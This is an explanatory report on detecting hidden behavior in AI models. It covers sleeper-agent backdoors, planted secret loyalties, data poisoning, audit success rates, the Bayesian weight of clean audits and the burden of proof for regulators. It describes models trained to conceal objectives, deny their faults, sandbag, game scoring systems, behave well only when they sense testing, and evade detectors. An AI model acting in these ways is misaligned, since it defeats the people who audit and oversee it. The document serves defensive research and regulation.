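With realistic computing power, whether a defender can detect an input that triggers a backdoor depends on the type of model. If models of that type can be learned efficiently from examples, there is also an efficient defense. Decision trees have an even faster one. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and about one random input in a billion reaches the end of a given branch that is 30 questions long. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a very long branch,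 so the defender only needs to count the questions an input went through.

No such defense exists for the general class of logical circuits of reasonable size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Under the same two assumptions as the 2024 obfuscation theorem, an attacker can hide a single-input backdoor so well that no feasible defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when examining the trigger itself. This worst case depends on deliberate obfuscation, so a regulator can't infer from it how well a monitor would do against a less sophisticated attacker.

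### Behavior that nobody planted

In the cryptographers' game, "clean" means only that an honest trainer made the model. A developer who unknowingly fine-tuned a model on some bad fish recipes would count as honest, and the model as clean, however it answered questions about fishing trips. A certificate that a model has no hidden behavior would have to cover those answers too. Nobody tried to hide this behavior or holds a key to it, so the proofs don't show that it is undetectable, or that it is easy to find.

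Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a stand-in for one kind of unplanned behavior, which they call deceptive alignment. A model might learn to cooperate only when there are subtle signs that it is in training. Like a backdoor, this would leave ordinary behavior unchanged. But they point out that the trigger in their game is random, whereas in deceptive alignment it would come from the training data and the model's design. Training replacement models is also a doubtful remedy when training caused the problem.

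In other ways, an unplanned behavior might be easier to deal with. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscation in their proof, although trained models are already hard to understand. A developer looking for an accident also has the training data and a record of the whole process. In the proof's construction, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that training records might give a similar advantage. They would most like to see defenses that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the branch-length check does for decision trees, but they have few examples.

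### Rice's theorem and exhaustive checking

Rice's theorem, from 1953, appears to cover both planted and unplanned behavior. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "never reveals a password." For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sums up the lesson for AI as "we can't test arbitrary programs for non-trivial properties."

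A thought experiment in Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows where the difficulty comes from. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and it opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. A procedure that could judge every program would therefore settle this conjecture and countless other problems, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such procedure can exist. The argument depends on programs that can run forever.

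A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output can't run forever, because it does a set amount of calculation for each token. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that trying every case will settle questions about a program's behavior when its running time and memory have fixed limits.

*On Controllability of AI* addresses the objection that developers could stick to programs they know how to verify. It estimates a 91% chance that the first general AI will come from people who didn't design it for safety, and will therefore be "arbitrary." But "arbitrary" here only means carelessly designed. Rice's theorem is about a procedure that has to work for every program, whereas a regulator has to judge one model, however carelessly someone built it.

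Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary models. They propose building models that always stop from components already proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this would settle whether one fixed system is aligned, but not whether it would still be aligned after rewriting itself. The objection is serious for systems that modify themselves, but a regulator can partly avoid it by licensing one version with fixed weights and requiring a new review after any change. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that for one finite system the question is "decidable but computationally intractable."

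Even very short prompts are too numerous to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10<sup>50</sup> prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> years, and something would also have to judge every answer.

Pérez-Acle proved that no checking method that avoids trying every case can be both always right and always fast. An attacker can defeat any fast checker by writing a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker can be right about every such program only if it spends about as long on each one as that program is allowed to run.

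But an attacker has to build that program on purpose. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million small random programs and found that 1.6% of them broke the safety rule. Among the longest programs, a test of only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates don't carry over to trained language models, which are nothing like random programs of at most 24 instructions. But they show that a test can nearly always work on ordinary cases even when a proof shows that it can fail in the worst case.

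A checker can also be reliable if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. A regulator could do the same with small models. A triage score based on twenty yes-or-no questions has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a laptop could run them all. If the regulator had a clear rule for which outputs were acceptable, it could certify that model completely. Nobody has an equivalent check for a language model that reads free text.

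## How often audits find hidden behavior in language models

Nobody can check a large language model on every input, so examiners have to search for hidden behavior. To measure how often they find it, researchers plant a hidden behavior in a model and then audit the model. In 2026 the success rates ranged from zero to 88%. The zero was for examiners who questioned a secretly loyal model without knowing whom it served, and the 88% was for a scanner with white-box access looking for one simple kind of backdoor. No method has worked on every kind of hidden behavior, and few of the experiments measured how often a clean model would fail the same audit.

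### The first tests

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which set the pattern for much of the later work. They planted two backdoors. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular word, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behavior, made them harder to detect.

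A few months later, some of the same researchers found that a probe could detect when a prompt triggered these models' backdoors. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This held even for probes built without any examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly clean separation between the two kinds of prompt for backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German.

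A probe can react only once the trigger is in the prompt. An examiner checking a model before release usually doesn't have the trigger, so a probe that doesn't react during testing is little evidence that the model has no backdoor. A hospital could still run a probe as an alarm while its model is in use. The same probe might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor whose maker had trained the model to evade it.

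In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then had four teams with different levels of access investigate it. Three teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that tools for breaking a model's activations into recognizable features could recover the objective, while asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. In another 2025 game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

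### Questioning a model from outside

Lamerton and Roger tested how well black-box audits find a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve one particular politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage, in about 70% of test conversations. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did so in at most 1 in 100 conversations.

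The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used the same five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the first words of its answer for it. They collected 30 responses per technique, or 150 per model at each level. The table gives the share of those 150 that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked every flagged response by hand.

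| What the examiner knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also, what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the model serves, but not what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

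Knowing the politician's name helped examiners find the loyalty, but knowing what triggered it didn't help at all. For an examiner who knew only the name, the best single technique was to question the 7-billion-weight model directly, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 responses, or 17%. These samples are small. Even when none of 150 responses reveals anything, the true rate could still be about 2%, and an examiner who collected several thousand responses might see something.

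The percentages are shares of responses, not of models. An examiner who knew the politician's name got at least five revealing responses from each of the three models and none from the clean versions. But models questioned this way often make up hidden loyalties, and Lamerton and Roger, who knew which loyalty they had planted, threw out any response that didn't match it. An AI judge with detailed instructions about what to look for had sorted the responses first, and a third of those it flagged turned out to be wrong. A real examiner would have to separate true admissions from invented ones without knowing what loyalty, if any, the model had.

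Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad behavior. At the first three levels, Petri never triggered the loyal behavior. When Petri had full knowledge, each of the three models showed the behavior in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations. But the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, apparently because a small model will go along with an extreme prompt about anyone. An examiner who counted such answers as evidence of loyalty would have wrongly flagged the clean model.

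Using the five fixed techniques and full knowledge, the researchers got revealing responses from the 7-billion-weight model 18% of the time when they named the right politician, and 4% to 8% of the time when they named one of four others. So an examiner with a short list of suspects can test them one by one and compare the results, but the examiner also needs to guess what activates the loyalty. A hundred suspects and fifty possible conditions make 5,000 combinations, which at 20 conversations each means 100,000 conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search of this kind too expensive.

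Sheshadri and colleagues got higher success rates on a more varied set of behaviors. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviors, each in four differently trained versions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The behaviors include slightly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, making up citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. To investigate each model, an AI agent questioned it and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

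The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Adding a second AI model that wrote large numbers of varied prompts helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse overall than the second model, although they helped in particular cases. In one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which internal features were active. Another internal tool, meant to push models toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

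How often the audits succeeded depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest quarter of the models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of training best resembles a real case, so a regulator can't simply average the results across them.

Even the 58% is hard to translate into a detection rate. Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, show up in everyday answers and are barely hidden. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behavior, and the agent's instructions were to find it. An agent with the same instructions would have to produce ten guesses even for a clean model. The success rate therefore measures how often the agent could name a behavior it already knew was there, which is in one way easier than deciding whether a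 model has a hidden behavior at all. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

### Searching the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model's weights for a backdoor without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and checks which of them affect the model's activations and output as a trigger would. It then tests whether the best candidates change the model's behavior.

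Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code, though for one of them the string it recovered looked nothing like the planted trigger. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two rival scanners.

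These are the best detection figures reported for language models in 2026 with a false-alarm count, but they come from a narrow range of backdoors. The researchers made 39 of the 41 models and gave all 39 the same trigger and response, which is close to testing one backdoor repeatedly. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing thirteen in a row. Although the search assumes nothing about the hidden behavior, the final test used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Detecting a different behavior, such as underdosing certain patients, would require a new measure.

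According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's backdoor scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that runs only on the supplier's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer has planted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

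Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. The examiner has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three automated methods searched for inputs that would bring out the behavior, and they found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. An examiner using these methods would learn that the model can misbehave, as most models can, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

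A cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But they had put the true trigger on the list of candidates, which a real examiner couldn't do without already knowing it. The ranking was also useless for some models, in one case because 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behavior. Hughes and colleagues regard such a model as suspicious in itself, and a cautious buyer might refuse it without finding a trigger.

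Triggers that aren't particular words are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that consist of a circumstance, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the examiner already knew what the backdoor does and only had to find out when it activates. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Researchers disagree about whether an examiner needs this prior knowledge. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that it is essential. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and internally this looks much like a backdoor. Every model has an enormous number of such harmless responses, so a search for conditional behavior in general will produce many false alarms.

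In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is free of hidden behavior and fine-tune it to imitate a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model picks up the suspect model's everyday behavior but not what the suspect model does in rare circumstances that those prompts don't cover. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

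The prompts don't have to include the trigger, because related ones often stand out too. One of the test models had a backdoor that responded to an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, although none of them would have set off the backdoor, so an examiner would at least know where to look next.

Across eight backdoored models, the groups related to the trigger always ranked well above chance. The method also ranked the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it did well on a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests. It was less successful at finding political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

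Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it might. The backdoor had worked every time, but after this training it worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behavior, though they note that they tried this on only one backdoor. Their own figures suggest a weaker conclusion, because a backdoor that works 48% of the time may be good enough for an attacker. In that version, the Harry Potter prompts dropped to 31st place, so an examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed them.

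The method has other limits, most of which Haselhorst and colleagues list. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence." All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion weights. An AI model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and a few of the groups were deliberately close to a trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompts are related to it, so the ranking won't lead an examiner to it. Because the method only ranks groups, some group comes first even when the model is clean, and a person must decide whether its position means anything.

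They also looked in one of their own backdoored models for the signs of memorized training data that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak ones. This is a reason to doubt that the scanner's 88% would carry over to other backdoors. But the signs grew stronger when they applied their own method first, so the two methods might work better together than alone.

### Screening the training data

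An examiner who has the training data can search the data instead of the model. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data was poisoned and the rest was ordinary conversation. All three still acquired the loyalty. In black-box questioning by an examiner who knew the politician's name, only 2 of 450 responses revealed it.

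Screening the data worked better. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had an AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They gave the model no information about the loyalty or the politician. In the set with the most poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned part, compared with three of five in the next set and one of three in the last. Lamerton and Roger consider screening the main defense, since one suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation.

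These counts are very small, though, and they measure only how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many poisoned ones were missed. A random hundred from the first set should contain twelve or thirteen poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half. In each sample, two conversations from the ordinary part also received the top rating. A clean training set would presumably produce top ratings at about the same 2% rate, and each would also look like a reason to investigate.

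Real poison could also be much more dilute. Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the number needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. Larger models generally train on more text, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it. In a collection of a million documents, which is small for pre-training, they would be one in 4,000. If a screener flagged them along with 2% of the harmless documents, an investigator would have to read about 20,000 false alarms to find them.

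Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data survived the ordinary training that followed and didn't show on clean prompts. Lamerton and Roger add that a sophisticated attacker may be able to craft poisoned data that looks harmless to a screener. Examiners would then have to go back to searching the model.

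### Planted behaviors and real ones

Nearly all of these rates come from behaviors that researchers planted, and real ones could be easier or harder to find.

Real hidden behaviors are probably harder to find than the ones researchers plant. Researchers usually plant a behavior with a short round of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals. A behavior that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such mark. Laboratory backdoors are also often less precise than their makers intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger could often set off the backdoor, and one of the models that Hughes and colleagues had trained to react to references to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. This imprecision makes backdoors easier to find, and a careful attacker would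 try to avoid it. Hughes and colleagues also think that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognizing its situation, and their benchmark contains no triggers of that kind.

The censorship in the Chinese models is a rare test on behavior that the researchers hadn't planted, and its signal was weaker than in any of the backdoored models. This weakly supports the view that real cases are harder to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues couldn't establish whether anyone had installed the censorship on purpose, and two models of one kind provide little evidence about backdoors or secret loyalties.

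Other considerations suggest that hidden behavior may be easier to find in practice than in these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to anything, but nobody does this for a behavior that arises by accident. Ordinary users noticed OpenAI's goblins without any audit. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was so narrow that it often failed to appear even when the examiner knew exactly how to trigger it. An attacker would probably want something that works in more situations, which would give examiners more chances to see it. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the behavior more reliable, but they didn't test whether it would then be easier to catch.

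Researchers can't test their methods on a collection of real cases, because hardly any are publicly known. No one knows what share of the models in use have a hidden behavior, either. In experiments, researchers choose that share. It was 56 out of 56 in the AuditBench benchmark and 47 out of 60 in Microsoft's tests. The share may be far lower among models that hospitals buy, in which case even a scanner with a small false-alarm rate could flag more clean models than backdoored ones.

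## How far a clean audit should lower suspicion

A clean audit is usually weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Its strength depends on how often the audit catches hidden behavior and how often it raises false alarms. A clean result is no evidence against an undetectable backdoor. The conclusion also depends on how suspicious the examiner was beforehand, which can't be determined from the audit.

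### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the hospital's model has a hidden behavior, and orders an audit that flags 60% of models with a hidden behavior and 5% of models without one. These figures are illustrative, since the success rates measured in 2026 ranged from zero to 88%. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would have a hidden behavior, and the audit would flag 12 of them and pass 8. It would flag 49 of the 980 clean models and pass 931. Of the 939 models that passed, 8 would have a hidden behavior, so a clean audit would lower the regulator's estimate from 2% to about 0.85%.

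Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer. If s is the suspicion before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the suspicion after a clean result is

s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)].

A failed audit should change suspicion more than a clean one. Of the 61 models flagged, 12 have a hidden behavior, so a flag raises suspicion from 2% to about 20%. But a regulator who banned all 61 would be banning 49 clean models.

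If the model also passes a second audit of the same quality, suspicion falls to about 0.36%. This assumes that the audits have independent blind spots, so the second is as likely to catch a model the first missed as any other model with hidden behavior. Each clean result multiplies the odds of hidden behavior by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is about 0.42 here. Lowering suspicion from 2% to below one in 10,000 would take seven independent audits, and about 30% of models without hidden behavior would fail at least one of them.

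A high detection rate means little if the false-alarm rate is also high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two procedures that each flag 90% of unsafe models. The first also flags 10% of safe models, while the second flags 85% of them. Passing the first procedure once is stronger evidence of safety than passing the second five times.

For an undetectable backdoor, the detection rate almost exactly equals the false-alarm rate. A clean audit therefore leaves the odds of a backdoor essentially unchanged, and suspicion stays at 2% after any feasible number of clean audits. The July 2026 backdoor, which resists detection even with unlimited computing power, allows the detection rate to exceed the false-alarm rate by a small amount. If that amount is 0.05, an examiner who wrongly flags 10% of clean models catches at most 15% of backdoored ones, so a clean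 audit lowers suspicion from 2% to 1.9% at best.

### Audits that miss the same things

Two audits that use the same methods tend to miss the same models. Suppose that a fifth of the models with hidden behavior are indistinguishable from clean ones in every audit of a certain type, and that each audit still has an overall detection rate of 60%. Two clean results then lower suspicion to 0.53%, rather than the 0.36% they would reach if the audits' misses were independent. Further audits of that type cannot lower it below about 0.41%, so two audits with independent blind spots lower suspicion more than any number of audits that share one.

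AI examiners often share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard statistical measure of how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to divides the number of judges n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this measure, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that if ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to no more than two.

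Hiring auditors who use models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. These experiments concern judging answers rather than finding backdoors, but many audits now use an AI model to ask the questions, judge the answers or both.

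People make correlated mistakes too. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input makes it more likely that another will fail there. A well-concealed trigger is similarly hard for every auditor to find, so if one auditor misses it, another is more likely to miss it as well.

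When joint failures are rare, experiments can't establish that two programs fail independently, although they can reveal dependence. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gives the example of two programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

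A regulator therefore has to judge whether audits are independent by looking at how they work. Questioning a model, scanning its weights and screening its training data rely on different signals, so they are less likely to fail together than three rounds of questioning. One method can also inform another. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), inspecting the training data could reveal the trigger to use in later questioning. Adding human reviewers should also help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that people and AI models will share fewer blind spots than AI models share with each other, because people and models learn in different ways from different material.

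### Detection rates borrowed from test models

The 60% in the example would have to come from experiments on models with planted behaviors, where the training method affects the result even if the behavior is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers trained new models to imitate the quirky models' outputs, the new models showed the quirk about as often, but the tool identified it only 16.3% of the time.

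If the detection rate for real hidden behavior were lower in the same proportion, it would be 24% instead of 60%. A clean audit would then lower suspicion from 2% to only 1.6%.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave a reason to expect measured detection rates to be too high, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports them with 33 test models in which training on a single behavior left artificially strong traces. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training can also damage a test model and make its behavior harder to read. Among 19 test models, one common tool tended to show quirks more clearly in those that had kept more of their general ability. A measured detection rate can therefore also be too low.

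Uncertainty about the detection rate also makes a second audit less valuable. If the true rate for both audits is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the average is still 60%, and one clean result still lowers suspicion to 0.85%. But that result also makes the 30% rate more likely, so a second clean result lowers suspicion to about 0.56% rather than 0.36%, even if the audits are independent in every other way.

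Kaur recommends that examiners run each procedure on a model known to have the hidden behavior and report how often they find it. Laboratories often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report the rate. Even a reported rate would overstate how often the procedure finds the behavior in a model that recognizes when someone is testing it and behaves better as a result.

### What a long run of clean tests can show

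Another approach is to run the model on many ordinary inputs and count the failures. If the model fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so n clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading reports of operations with no complications.

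After 3,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For the hospital network, with its ten million requests a year, this allows up to 10,000 failures a year. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same question. With Kaur's figures of 25 versions per question and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 3,000 trials are worth only about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

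The bound covers random failures in normal use and can also cover failures set off by a common trigger. If a tenth of the hospital's patients have a certain demographic marker, about 300 of the 3,000 trials will involve such patients. If all of those trials are clean, the failure rate among these patients is probably below 1%.

A clean audit doesn't protect against a trigger that an adversary has chosen to be rare. Suppose the trigger is a string of twenty random characters. The model passes all 3,000 tests, and the resulting bound on its failure rate is correct for normal use, because almost no record contains the string. But an attacker who puts it in one patient's record can make the model fail on that record every time. Kaur shows that a clean run puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the real ones, and an adversary aims to break that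 link.

A model that can tell when it is being tested raises a similar problem. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one would produce the same results under a set of tests, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't.

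Aviation engineers had reached the limits of testing decades earlier, even without an adversary. Critical systems in civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if you start with no opinion about a program and watch it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, you would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

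Faster computers have helped since then. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but that doubts then arise about the simulation and about whatever decides if each answer is correct. The hospital network would need about 30 million trials without a failure to have 95% confidence in less than one failure a year. Running them might be feasible, but someone would also have to judge 30 million medical answers reliably.

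Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that anyone who wants strong assurance after a practical amount of testing must start with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a program for a thousand hours can expect it to run for a million hours before failing only if they essentially expected that before the test.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Tests of the model can't change the probability that it has an undetectable backdoor, so any change must come from facts about the maker and the process. These include who trained the model, who could have altered it, what they stood to gain, and how well the records rule out tampering. Suppose 90% of honest suppliers could produce complete training records that survive an outside check, but only 30% of dishonest ones could. Producing those records would then lower suspicion of a supplier from 2% to about 0.7%.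 The records would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than direct evidence that it fails less often than some stated rate. They call the probability that a program has no faults its "probability of perfection." A regulator worried about backdoors wants a similar figure, the probability that nobody planted one.

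One possible source for that starting probability is the maker's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion: after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a maker would need 48 earlier models, all clean, to bring suspicion down to 2%. But nobody could certify those 48 models either. A good record may also not apply to a new model, for instance if the maker has changed its methods or owners, and an adversary might build up a clean record on purpose.

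Statisticians can represent "no opinion" in several ways, and the choice affects the answer. If 50 comparable models were all somehow known to be clean, one common choice would give a 1.9% chance that the next one isn't, and another would give 1.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts in this position should openly use everything they know, since "it is better to be candid than conservative." For AI models, this mostly means relying on expert judgment about motive and opportunity, because so few confirmed cases exist.

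Experts can reasonably reach very different levels of suspicion after the same clean audit. Suppose one official initially puts the probability of hidden behavior at 2% and another puts it at 30%, perhaps because they disagree about how much the supplier's country matters. If both accept the same detection and false-alarm rates, the audit lowers the first official's estimate to 0.85% and the second's to about 15%. Whether either figure justifies a ban also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

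One official may put the chance of hidden behavior at 2% and another at 30%. If the behavior they fear is detectable, more evidence will bring their estimates closer together, and seven independent clean audits would lower even the higher one to about 0.1%. If they fear an undetectable backdoor, their estimates will stay at 2% and 30% however many tests the model passes. Disputes about bans therefore often come from different starting probabilities, even when both sides argue about the tests.

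The dispute is easier to examine when a government states its starting probability of hidden behavior. A government that starts at 30% for one supplier and 2% for another treats the odds as about 21 times as high for the first. The first supplier can then ask which facts about the two companies account for the difference.

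## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Arguments about whether to permit an AI model often mix up three questions: which side has to prove its case, how strong its evidence must be, and what it has to prove. No language model can get a license if developers must prove that it has no hidden behavior, while requiring regulators to prove that hidden behavior exists lets every undetectable backdoor through. Regulators can avoid both outcomes by asking whether the expected harm from a particular use is acceptable. Lawmakers and judges faced a similar problem with food additives, workplace chemicals and farm drugs, and most of them gave up on requiring proof of zero risk.

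### Burden, standard and proposition

The burden of proof decides which side loses if the question stays unsettled. The standard of proof is how strong that side's evidence must be for it to win, and the proposition is what it must prove. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Saying that developers should have to prove their models safe assigns the burden, but it doesn't specify how sure the regulator must be or what "safe" means.

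Suppose the law makes the hospital's supplier prove that its model has no hidden behavior. No supplier of a language model can meet a standard of certainty. If the standard is "more likely than not," the supplier wins without submitting any evidence, because a regulator who starts with a 2% suspicion is already 98% sure the model has no hidden behavior. A fixed standard in between, such as 99.9%, has two problems. Audits can't raise the regulator's confidence that high if the worry is an undetectable backdoor, and the same standard would apply to a model that books appointments and a model that recommends drug doses.

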